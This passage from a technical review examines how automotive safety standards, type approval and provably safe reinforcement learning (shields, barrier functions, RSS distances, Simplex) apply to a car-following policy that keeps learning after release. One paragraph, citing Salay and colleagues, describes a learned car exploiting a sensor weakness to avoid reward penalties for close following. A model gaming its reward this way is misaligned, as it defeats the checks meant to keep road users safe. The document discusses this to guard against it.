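Much of the prior belief in a piece of automotive software comes from the methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262, most of which were designed for conventional programs. Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in the 2011 edition, 34 of them for individual software units, and assessed whether developers could apply each of the 34 to a machine-learning component directly, after adaptation, or not at all. About 40% of the 34 fell into the last group. For example, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no counterpart in a neural network. Boundary-value analysis applies directly because it uses only inputs and outputs. Fault injection also applies directly, and testers can do it by breaking links in the network or changing its weights at random. A walk-through, where people read the code together, would need adaptation. Most of the highly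 recommended techniques that apply directly are for the lower ASILs.

A longer analysis, by Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, separates two causes of the trouble. Some functions have no complete specification, because nobody can write down what counts as a pedestrian. And people cannot interpret some models, neural networks above all. For each obstacle, Salay and Czarnecki calculated the share of methods that survive:

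$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

Here $R(m,a)$ is 2 if the standard highly recommends method $m$ at ASIL $a$ and 1 if it merely recommends it, and $C(m)$ is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 otherwise. The averages over the four ASILs are:

| Obstacle | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 50% | 52% |
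| A specification, but no interpretable model | 26% | 97% |

The second row is fairly close to the car-following policy. The policy's network is opaque, but engineers can state much of what it must do, including the minimum braking required for a given gap and closing speed. Almost all the testing methods therefore still apply, but most of the verification methods don't. These shares assume a model that doesn't change after training. When there is a new policy every morning, the remaining methods divide into those a computer can repeat overnight and those that need people. For example, a computer can run a batch of simulated cut-ins overnight, but experts probably can't review the results every night of the year.

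The point about people matters because of another requirement Salay and Czarnecki discuss. They argue that, at every ASIL, each failure of a software unit on its test set is serious and needs careful assessment. Engineers accept a small error rate in hardware because random failures are unavoidable, but they can eliminate every software error on a known input. A learned component usually fails some of its test cases. A team with a frozen policy can spend weeks investigating each failure, but in the learning fleet a person or a program has to judge the failures before the morning traffic.

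Salay and Czarnecki propose that, at the start of development, any safety requirement that programmers can acceptably implement must be programmed. Programmers would implement the detection of every obstacle within 10 metres, but not the detection of every pedestrian. When a component has requirements of both types, Salay and Czarnecki suggest splitting it. Applied to car-following, their rule leads to the same division between safety layer and policy as ASIL decomposition, though they base the rule on the limits of specification.

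Both analyses concentrate on supervised learning, in which developers give the model examples with the right answers. The 2017 analysis also contains one warning about reinforcement learning that closely fits the example. A car that loses reward for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer measures how close it is. Salay and colleagues trace such hazards to faults in the reward function and conclude that ISO 26262 already accommodates them. That seems reasonable for a frozen policy, because a tester has a chance of finding the exploit before release, but an online learner can discover it after release, for example when slush covers the radar in its second winter.

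### ISO 21448 and the operating phase

If slush on the radar counts as a cause of functional insufficiency rather than a fault, it falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard expressly includes the functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms in its scope. The team looks for *triggering conditions*, the features of a situation that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. It then evaluates the remaining risk in known scenarios, estimates the risk in unknown ones, and decides whether to recommend release.

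The result of such an evaluation depends on the policy. A lorry pulling out 26 metres ahead is still a known scenario a month later, but a finding that the car handles it well may be out of date if the policy has since learned to approach lorries faster.

The 2022 edition added a clause on operation, with topics for field observation and a process for evaluating and resolving problems. Under this clause, people supervise a released function and can then modify it. The introduction and the clause headings mention no function that modifies itself, so they neither permit nor prohibit online learning. The general duty still applies, so any risk that learning introduces would have to be reasonable.

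### ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) as a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full international standard. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI elements and ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. It isn't limited to particular AI methods or vehicle functions, and it includes cases outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its own performance.

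The car-following policy meets the document's definition of an AI model, which Nolte and colleagues summarise as a construct that infers results from data and is not completely defined by human knowledge. A safety layer that applies a fixed braking formula does not meet the definition, so it stays under ISO 26262.

Conformance to ISO/PAS 8800 shows that a team has constructed and evaluated an assurance argument, but the argument can still be wrong. ISO considers AI applications and techniques too varied for detailed process or product requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, so the document concentrates on principles for a project-specific argument. Clause 8 covers the argument's context, the categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the argument. Annex B provides an example argument and Annex C an analysis of the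 gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. Both annexes are informative, so they offer guidance but are not binding.

Clause 14, on operation, comes closest to addressing a component that learns. It includes continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, the collection of field data and the evaluation of field risk. One heading, "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", describes fleet retraining, in which a retrained component is validated and approved before deployment. A policy that updates itself after every action leaves no time for validation or approval. The example fleet merges its changes at night, so an automatic test could run before morning. It is unclear from the heading alone whether a test without a human decision would count as approval.

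The document presents its detailed method for deriving safety requirements under the heading of supervised learning. Part of that method limits how often the AI's output may be insufficient, so the team must define what makes an output wrong. In supervised learning, an output is wrong when it differs from the correct label, but in reinforcement learning no label gives the correct acceleration behind a lorry. The team could count a request as wrong when it falls more than 1 m/s² short of the necessary braking, but other choices, such as how much room to leave on a crowded ring road, would still have no right answer.

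The most direct evidence on learning in operation comes from a footnote by Nolte and colleagues, who report that ISO/PAS 8800 calls it "online methods". According to page 145 of the document, online methods for retraining, for instance to follow a shift in the data, can be subject to "other requirements". The contents list places that page among the informative annexes. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore does not forbid learning in operation, but the quoted passage does not specify what the other requirements are. Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz, MAN and the chipmaker Infineon, treat such systems as "a whole additional category of challenges" and confine their paper to offline training.

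Chen and colleagues give a description more favourable to online learning, in which the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle includes continuous learning and adaptation from real-world data. Given the heading about re-approval, this probably means retraining by the developer rather than permission for a car to change its own policy while driving. They also find that existing assurance frameworks for autonomous systems do not fully address learning at run time, so a manufacturer cannot easily take the missing requirements from those frameworks.

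Another objection applies to both frozen and learning models. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that the earlier standards don't provide that translation for systems that drive without constant supervision. Online learning makes the translation harder because, if the policy learns to follow other vehicles more closely, each missed detection becomes more dangerous, and an error rate that was acceptable before may become too high.

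In February 2026, ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to the stage "to be revised". By May, it had marked two preliminary projects for a successor, numbered 8800-1 and 8800-2, as abandoned. ISO evidently intends a revision, but it is unclear from these records what form it will take or how it will treat online methods. A third edition of ISO 26262 is also being developed, and until it appears, teams conform to the 2018 edition.

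### Two worked applications of ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to traffic-sign detection. Under the vehicle-level analysis, the component must detect stop signs in 95% of camera frames when the sign is within 80 metres. Hawkins converts this and two related requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a measure that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. The data are about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes. The team removes signs that don't exist in Britain, trains staff to label partly hidden signs and adds synthetic images of heavy rain. It then trains many candidate models, discards those that miss the requirements and picks the one with the best balance between missed and false detections. People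 outside the development team prepare the verification images. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

Nearly every step requires a dataset that people can inspect before training and a model that they can select afterwards. An online learner trains on the previous day's traffic data, which nobody has reviewed and which the previous day's policy influenced. For example, a policy that always leaves a 60-metre gap collects no experience of 30-metre gaps. The learner also produces only one successor each night, so there are no candidates to choose from. A team could add both steps by filtering the data and training several successors in parallel, but it would have to automate the judgements that Hawkins assigns to people. His example ends with the verification of the trained model, so it provides no template for the operating phase.

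*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a neural network that estimates how much charge an electric car's battery holds. A wrong estimate can cause the battery to overcharge and, in extreme cases, to heat itself uncontrollably. A simple monitor outside the network checks voltage and temperature and blocks any estimate that could cause this. The monitor falls under ISO 26262, and the trained model falls under the tailored process of ISO/PAS 8800. The same division would presumably apply to a car-following function with a safety layer.

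In this arrangement, Skoglund and colleagues require the monitor to be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component. Otherwise, the complex component keeps some of the safety requirements. If the monitor didn't cover even one failure mode of the car-following policy, such as braking so hard that the car behind can't stop, the policy would have safety requirements of its own, and a nightly update could violate them.

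As batteries age, data from new cells gradually become less relevant. Instead of an estimator that keeps learning, Skoglund and colleagues ask for in-service monitoring that continuously checks whether the assumptions behind the training data still hold. The assessed model stays unchanged, and the manufacturer can see when to replace it.

### Automated driving systems, general AI and UL 4600

If nobody is watching the road, the car-following function becomes part of an automated driving system. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), known as ISO/TS 5083, covers the design, verification, validation and operation of these systems and replaces a technical report from 2020. It includes a layered safety case, the monitoring of vehicles in the field and about two pages on change management during operation. An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. A rule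 about self-changing policies would belong under change management, but that heading could equally refer to ordinary software updates. It shows only that the document covers changes to systems after release.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses AI and functional safety in any industry, and the survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists it under information technology and AI, not road vehicles. As a technical report, it provides guidance but no requirements. It classifies an application by *usage level*, the kind of task the AI performs, and by *technology class*, the extent to which existing safety standards can establish that the technology is safe enough. In Class I, existing standards suffice, which for a car means ISO 26262. A policy that rewrites itself can hardly belong in Class I, given its effects on change management and proven-in-use credit. Neither scale records whether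 learning continues after release, so a frozen network and an online learner with the same task could receive the same usage level.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, emphasises change more than the ISO documents do. Wagner and Carlan (2024), who have experience writing and applying the standard, stress in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that it requires developers to analyse how system changes affect the safety case. They treat the case as a living document that developers update, review and republish after every safety-relevant change. They also say that Part 10 of ISO 26262 requires planning for this maintenance, although Part 10 consists of guidelines.

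Their framework comes closer than the ISO documents to accommodating a fleet that learns. Its "live" safety cases link each claim to the latest evidence, detect automatically which claims a change affects, and attach measured indicators that warn when a claim may be false. If evidence from operation contradicts a claim, the operator may have to ground the fleet until the developers have diagnosed the cause. The framework also calls for arguments structured to limit the effect of foreseeable changes, which would include a nightly policy update. However, Wagner and Carlan don't describe a component that learns in the vehicle. Their method detects affected claims automatically, but the developers would still have to judge every morning whether those claims hold, unless the case rests on the safety layer alone.

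### Type approval and software updates

Manufacturers conform to these standards largely because of contracts and good practice, but in the European Union, Japan and many other places, the law requires an authority to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal standards. Whether a vehicle that keeps learning is still the same vehicle matters most for approval, because the cars on the road have to match the type that the authority examined.

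UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to have a certified management system for software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether the change affects any system with a type approval, and it must keep records of which software each vehicle carries. An update that affects an approved characteristic may require an extension of the approval or a new one. Other updates can go ahead once the manufacturer has assessed and documented them.

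The regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including a change to configuration parameters. In the example fleet, each morning's shared policy arrives as a package with new parameters, so it very probably counts as an update, and the manufacturer would have to make 365 assessments a year. If each car learned alone, no package would arrive, and on a literal reading the regulation might not apply. That would be odd, because 1,000 cars with 1,000 different policies are further from the approved type than a fleet that shares one. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the literal reading without asking the authority.

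Whether a learned change to the driving policy needs approval depends on what the authority approved. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver attends to something else, sets minimum following distances. A policy that could learn to follow more closely than that would affect an approved characteristic. If a fixed layer enforces the distances and the policy can vary only within those limits, the manufacturer can reasonably argue that the approved behaviour is unchanged, but the authority decides whether to accept that argument.

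The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations has also been preparing a general regulation on automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. The drafts combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, an assessment of a safety case, tests, and monitoring and reporting in service. A manufacturer's exact duties will depend on the adopted text and its date of entry into force. Online learning would probably meet resistance when the authority assesses the safety case, because the authority will want to know before approval whether the case covers policies the vehicle has not yet learned. A manufacturer can't show this by promising to report problems later.

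### The EU AI Act

The definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Nolte and colleagues criticise this definition as extremely broad. The Act ordinarily requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. However, if such a system continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment.

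That exception would suit the car-following fleet well, but it doesn't apply to cars directly, because most of the Act doesn't apply to products covered by certain laws, including those on vehicle type approval. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain further rules under the vehicle laws. Under one of those requirements, developers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The exception for changes determined in advance is in the Act's rules on conformity assessment rather than in those requirements, so the Commission has no corresponding duty to consider it for the vehicle rules.

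Vehicle law could adopt the idea anyway. At approval, a manufacturer would declare which parameters may change, how quickly, and within which limits on the car's behaviour, and the authority would approve the whole range of permitted changes at once. For a neural network, limits on the parameters would mean little, for the same reason they fail as calibration data. The declaration would have to limit the acceleration commands that reach the brakes and the motor, and the manufacturer would have to prove that no policy can exceed those limits.

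## Evidence from proof: safety layers that bound what the learner can do

The proof has to be about the safety layer, because nobody can prove much about a policy that the fleet hasn't learned yet. If the layer allows only accelerations that keep the car safe under stated assumptions, the proof holds for any policy the fleet learns.

### An induction that leaves out the policy

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of the argument. A *safety function* $\varphi$ takes a state and a proposed action and returns 1 (verified) or 0 (not verified), under the condition that

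$$\varphi(s,a)=1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{every possible next state } s' \text{ is safe and has some } a' \text{ with } \varphi(s',a')=1 .$$

Requiring $s'$ to have a verified action of its own makes the layer reject actions that lead to states that are safe now but cannot be kept safe. For example, a gap of 12 metres is safe at this instant, but if the car is closing at 20 m/s, no brakes will keep it safe, so the layer has to reject the earlier action that led there. Safety at every step then follows by induction. The car starts in a state with at least one verified action, and the layer executes only verified actions, so each next state is safe and again has a verified action.

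This guarantee covers learning, including exploration, because a random trial action goes through the same check as any other. Krasowski and colleagues contrast it with soft constraints, under which the learner can try anything and only gradually becomes safer, and with probabilistic methods, which occasionally allow an unsafe action.

The safety function may reject actions that would have been safe, but it must never accept an unsafe one. That requires a *conformant* model, which includes everything the real car and the surrounding traffic can do. The model can be much simpler than reality as long as its simplifications are pessimistic. When engineers can't put firm bounds on the traffic or the measurement errors, they can only limit the probability of a violation, which is the subject of *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

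An influential early safety layer is the *shield* that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They compute the shield in advance by solving a game between the environment and the system. The environment can produce any observation that the model allows, and the system responds with an action. The shield blocks every action after which the environment could force an unsafe state. One of their examples is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve adds up to 2 litres a second and, to limit wear, has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because from 94 litres three seconds of full inflow could bring the tank to 100.

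Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification and interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could turn that action into a violation. Both proofs assume that the real environment stays within the model. If it doesn't, the game counts as won and the shield is no longer guaranteed to prevent violations. A car's environment could leave the model if the vehicle ahead hit a stationary lorry and stopped faster than any brakes could stop it. Krasowski and colleagues describe a partial remedy from Fulton and Platzer's work on adaptive cruise control, a monitor that compares each observed transition with the model to detect when the model is wrong.

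### Masking, replacement and projection

Safety layers differ in what they do with an action that fails the check. In the earlier example, a lorry pulls out 26 metres ahead and the car needs to brake at 2 m/s², but the policy outputs only 0.5 m/s².

*Action masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the policy chooses in steps of 0.5 m/s², only braking at 2, 2.5 or 3 m/s² remains. *Action replacement* lets the policy propose braking at 0.5 m/s², then substitutes a verified action, either a fixed response such as braking at 3 m/s² or a random pick from the verified range. *Action projection* substitutes the verified action closest to the proposal, here braking at 2 m/s².

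The safety proof is the same for all three layers, so the choice between them depends on how well the policy learns and how easy the layer is to build. Krasowski and colleagues compared them on an inverted pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Learners protected by any of the layers never violated the safety limits, while unprotected learners still did after their training had converged. On the drone, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened significantly less than the other two. With a penalty for each intervention, replacement and projection both earned more on the drone than the unprotected learners did on average.

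Projection puts the system on the edge of the verified range, where a few bad proposals in a row leave little room and small numerical errors can make an action unsafe. With the lorry, braking at exactly 2 m/s² leaves no reserve for brakes that respond late. Masking is easy when the learner chooses from a fixed list of actions, but nobody has an efficient general method for continuous ones. A short list can also reduce performance. Krasowski and colleagues cite a driving study in which a learner using masking with only three actions reached the goal less often than one using projection.

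Neither benchmark uses a car, but Krasowski and colleagues expect the results to transfer because engineers often reduce a complex system to a simple model with an added disturbance. That is plausible for car-following, whose state consists of three numbers, but less so for a crowded junction.

### Barrier functions and reachable sets

A *control barrier function* $h(s)$ expresses how far the system is from the edge of its safe set. It is positive inside the set and zero at the edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory and discusses experiments with automotive safety systems. If the state changes at the rate $\dot s = m(s) + b(s)\,a$, the layer accepts an action $a$ only if

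$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\big(m(s)+b(s)\,a\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(s)\big).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. If, for example, $\alpha(h)=\lambda h$, the margin $h$ can shrink towards zero no faster than exponentially, so it never becomes negative.

For the car-following function behind a vehicle at constant speed, a suitable barrier function is

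$$h = g - g_{\min} - \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2B},$$

where $g$ is the gap, $\Delta v$ the closing speed and $B$ the braking limit of 3 m/s². The last term is the distance the car would still lose if it braked at the limit until the speeds matched. While the car is closing in, $h$ changes at the rate $-\Delta v\,(1 + a/B)$, and the condition becomes

$$a \;\le\; B\left(\frac{\lambda h}{\Delta v} - 1\right).$$

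Behind the lorry, $h = 26 - 10 - 64/6 \approx 5.3$ metres. With $\lambda = 0.5$ per second, the layer requires braking of at least 2 m/s². The minimum is 2.5 m/s² with $\lambda = 0.25$ and 1 m/s² with $\lambda = 1$, though with $\lambda = 1$ it may rise later. At the edge of the safe set, where $h = 0$, the minimum is exactly 3 m/s², which the function can deliver, so an acceptable action always exists as long as the lorry holds its speed.

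Finding $h$ was easy here because the physics is simple, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that it isn't trivial in general, especially among moving obstacles. *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, uses a barrier function to supervise throttle and brake together, adjust unsafe actions gently instead of overriding them, and penalise the learner for each adjustment. The thesis reports better safety under disturbances and adversarial inputs.

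A *reachable-set check* drops the assumption of constant speed. The layer computes all the states that could follow an action and tests the worst one. Suppose that over the next half-second the lorry could brake at up to 2 m/s² or accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and that the gap reading could be off by half a metre. If the car brakes at 0.5 m/s², the worst outcome is a gap of 21.3 metres and a closing speed of 8.75 m/s. Even if the lorry then held its speed, the car would have to brake at 3.4 m/s², which exceeds its limit, so the layer rejects the request. If the car brakes at 2 m/s², it would have to brake at 2.8 m/s² in the worst outcome, and the request passes this step. A full check must repeat this process until it reaches a state that is certain to stay safe, such as both vehicles at a standstill.

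According to Krasowski and colleagues, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs analysis, an exact method, takes too much computation beyond about four state variables. Methods that enclose the reachable states in simple geometric shapes scale much better but reject more safe actions.

### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance

For one car following another, a short formula can replace the repeated check. The formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. RSS turns the legal duty of care into rules that a driving decision must satisfy, regardless of how the software that makes the decision is built.

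The following distance comes from a worst case. The car ahead, at speed $v_l$, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_l$, and stops after $v_l^2/(2b_l)$. The car behind, at speed $v$, takes a response time $\rho$ to react and may meanwhile still be accelerating at $a$. It covers $v\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$, reaches the speed $v + a\rho$, and then brakes at $b$ or harder. It stops in time if the initial gap is at least

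$$d = v\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}.$$

Let both cars travel at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during the response, own braking of at least 6 m/s², and braking of at most 8 m/s² by the car ahead. Then

$$d = 15 + 0.25 + \frac{31^2}{12} - \frac{30^2}{16} \approx 15.25 + 80.1 - 56.25 \approx 39 \text{ metres}.$$

Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the car behind is faster from the first moment of braking until it stops, so the gap is smallest at the end. The formula already covers the worst possible policy, since it assumes that the policy requests its maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² throughout the response time, while the car ahead is braking.

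The other numbers describe brakes, tyres, computers and other people's cars, and the distance is sensitive to all of them:

| Changed assumption | Required gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 39 m |
| The car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 50 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 60 m |
| Own braking falls to 4 m/s² on a wet road | 79 m |
| Own braking is limited to 3 m/s² | 119 m |

On the wet road, the car ahead would probably lose grip too. If its braking fell in proportion, to 5.3 m/s², 51 metres would be enough. Designers can't count on that, because the other car may have better tyres or be on a drier stretch. The last row is for the version of the function without an attentive driver. If the layer were held to the policy's comfort limit of 3 m/s², the car would need a gap of four seconds, so the layer must be allowed to brake much harder than the policy.

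*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the rule for braking and accelerating in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks each step of a proof. The proof shows that no collision occurs, whichever of the actions allowed by the rule the controller chooses. A further step translates the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the safety result, which reduces the risk that the code differs from what was proved.

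In a safety case, the proof shows only that the gap is sufficient if the car can brake at 6 m/s², the layer responds within half a second, and other such conditions hold. The proof can't establish these conditions, so each needs its own evidence from tests, inspection or measurement while driving. Load, tyres and worn brakes affect these conditions, and they were also reasons for wanting a learning component. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the parameter values to discussion with regulators, so an assessor would have to accept the 6 m/s² figure as well as the proof.

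### Simplex, and a controller that retrains behind it

The *Simplex* arrangement switches controllers instead of correcting single actions. It has an unverified advanced controller that performs well, a simpler verified baseline controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to RSS, refers to an early paper on Simplex as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they run, which is close to the problem the learning fleet faces.

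Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, explain the switching rule with a simulated rover that crosses a field of obstacles. The rover travels at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it can stop within 0.2 metres. The decision module simulates the next tenth of a second under the neural controller's proposed action. If the action would bring the rover closer to an obstacle than its braking distance plus a 0.21-metre margin, the baseline controller takes over. It brakes the rover to a stop, turns it to a safe heading and drives on. The neural controller regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

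In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stays out of action after a switch. Phan and colleagues instead retrain it, which makes their version a case of online reinforcement learning. While the baseline controller drives, the neural controller keeps proposing actions, but the system does not execute them. The software simulates one step of each proposed action, gives a reward of -20,000 if the action would have triggered a switch, and updates the network. These updates happen only while the baseline controller is driving, so the network never changes during its own manoeuvre.

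In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the decision module switched in 456, or 4.6%. This produced about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested four stages of the network on the same 1,000 starting points, without the layer's help:

| Retraining updates | Runs in which the switch condition occurred | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
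| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

The learning was less smooth than the table suggests. After 20,000 updates, the average return was lower than before retraining, although it was far higher by the end. A fleet would have driven with that worse version too, and only the safety layer would have kept it safe. Still, the 71,000 updates improved the network more than a further 3 million steps of ordinary training did, because they concentrated on situations where the network had failed.

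The obstacles didn't move, and they were in the same places during training and testing. The baseline controller could also stop the rover in the field without endangering anyone, but stopping a car in a motorway lane is dangerous. The fallback for car-following would have to be something like a conventional cruise control that keeps the RSS distance, and the manufacturer would have to verify all of it.

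### Experiments with driving

Alshiekh and colleagues also tested their shield on a simulated car that learns to drive around a block. The car moves 3 pixels per step in a 480-by-480-pixel scene, and the only hazard is a wall. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

Later work has moved to more realistic traffic. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022) puts a rule-based safety controller in charge whenever the learned one would violate the safety constraint, and tests the pair in simulation at a junction without traffic lights. Niu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable safety decision-making for autonomous vehicles*, build the RSS rules into the learning agent in a framework called safety assurance reinforcement learning (SARL). Yan, Cui and colleagues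 (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, combine a safe-distance rule with several specialised networks and a "reward machine", which tracks the stages of a task and adjusts the reward to them. In simulated two-lane traffic with random behaviour, they report substantially better safety and efficiency than the best earlier methods. This result is relative, though, and a safety case would need to establish whether the distance rule ever failed and why.

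*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) uses real traffic recorded by Waymo and the nuPlan project. The agent receives predictions of future violations from a second model. This raised its success rate and reduced the penalties it incurred for violations, with effect sizes between 0.65 and 0.86 (values near 1 mean that the new method does better in almost every comparison). The agent also handled noisy observations better. The predictor is learned, so it offers no proof of safety, but it could still be useful underneath a proven layer, because a policy that anticipates violations needs fewer interventions.

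Recent work has also made shields easier to build. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a short script generates the model from the simulated environment and computes the shield once, before training, assuming a worst-case adversary. Computing the shield in advance suits a safety case because assessors can examine the finished shield. But the paper's environments are small grids, and Krasowski and colleagues consider such precomputation often infeasible for continuous states like speed and distance, where the safety layer must run its checks while the car drives.

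There is little evidence from physical experiments. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning, 18 of which deal with autonomous driving. Only two of those 18 appear to include physical experiments, one on a small-scale model car. The off-road vehicle in *Beyond Safe Execution* learned with a protective layer in place, but on a test site. The claim that a layer prevents collisions in motorway traffic therefore rests on the proof and on simulation.

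### Wrong inputs and missing options

A safety layer won't brake for a lorry that the perception system has missed. Krasowski and colleagues list this among the main limitations of the whole approach. The guarantee holds only if the perception system reports the state correctly within known error bounds, so engineers have to verify perception as well.

The safety layer can handle small measurement errors by adding them to the required distance. If the measured speed of the car ahead can be 1 m/s too high and the measured gap 2 metres too long, the required gap grows from 39 to about 45 metres and the proof still holds. No margin compensates for a vehicle that the sensors miss entirely, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect any object. They add that developers can validate perception offline, on large sets of labelled recordings,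 but they consider offline validation impossible for driving decisions.

Online learning weakens that last point. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit in a footnote, what the sensors detect depends on how the car drives. They expect developers to address this by artificially varying the recorded data. If the policy learns to follow lorries at 45 metres instead of 70, the camera's view contains more spray and less of the road ahead. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, but the measured error bounds it uses may well. The team would have to measure them over the whole range of gaps and speeds the layer permits, including those no current policy uses.

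Sometimes no safe action exists. When the lorry pulls out 26 metres ahead, for example, the gap is shorter than the 65 metres RSS requires at these speeds. If the lorry holds its speed, gentle braking is enough, but if it brakes at 8 m/s², a collision is unavoidable. The induction no longer applies because the car is in a state from which the layer can't guarantee safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show a more extreme case, in which a car is boxed in by others and can do nothing to rule out a crash.

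Researchers usually respond by weakening the specification to *legal safety*, under which a collision that another driver made inevitable doesn't count as a violation. RSS similarly aims for the automated car never to cause an accident and to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The weaker specification makes the theorem true again, but ISO 26262 rates harm regardless of who caused it, so the safety case would need separate evidence on how often such cut-ins happen and how they end. The policy influences how often they happen, because more drivers pull in when the car leaves a larger gap.

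### Hazards behind the car and limits that are too tight

Hard braking by the safety layer makes the car less likely to hit the vehicle ahead but more likely to be hit from behind. If the layer brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s to a standstill, a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of 45 metres. Many drivers on a busy motorway keep less. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the same driver, still braking at 6 m/s², needs only about 7 metres. Hard braking in response to a false alarm, such as a radar echo from a bridge, could therefore cause a rear-end collision.

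The safety layer does much less harm if it releases the brakes as soon as the check passes again, because one second of braking at 6 m/s² requires a gap of only about 9 metres behind. Engineers can also reduce this hazard by using a barrier function with a small $\lambda$, which intervenes earlier and more gently, but more often. A safety case can't rely on every following driver keeping a safe distance, even though they have a duty to do so. The manufacturer needs a second safety goal that limits unnecessary braking, and this will sometimes conflict with the first. When it does, full braking is right only if the danger in front is real, and the vehicle again depends on perception to judge that.

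Pessimistic assumptions also rule out useful behaviour. In an extreme case mentioned by Krasowski and colleagues, a vehicle stands at the side of the road forever because every other action fails the check. More realistically, a layer that always uses the wet-road value of 4 m/s² enforces a gap of 79 metres at 30 m/s, or 2.6 seconds, in all weather. A driver who prefers to follow at 1.8 seconds would never get that gap, even though the policy has learned the preference. The policy could still learn to save energy and brake smoothly at longer distances, but these smaller benefits do less to justify the work of assuring a learning component.

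*A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) raises the same concern, that safety constraints can leave the learner too little room to explore, and proposes adjustable limits. A car-following layer, for example, could require a gap of 39 metres on dry roads and 79 on wet ones. The proof would then have to cover the adjustment. If the layer estimates the road's grip and can overestimate it, the accuracy of that estimate becomes a separate safety requirement. If a learning algorithm adjusts the limit, the layer is no longer the fixed component on which the argument depends. A switch between two proven settings, with the longer distance as the default, would be much easier to defend than a continuously tuned limit.

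### A learner that relies on the layer

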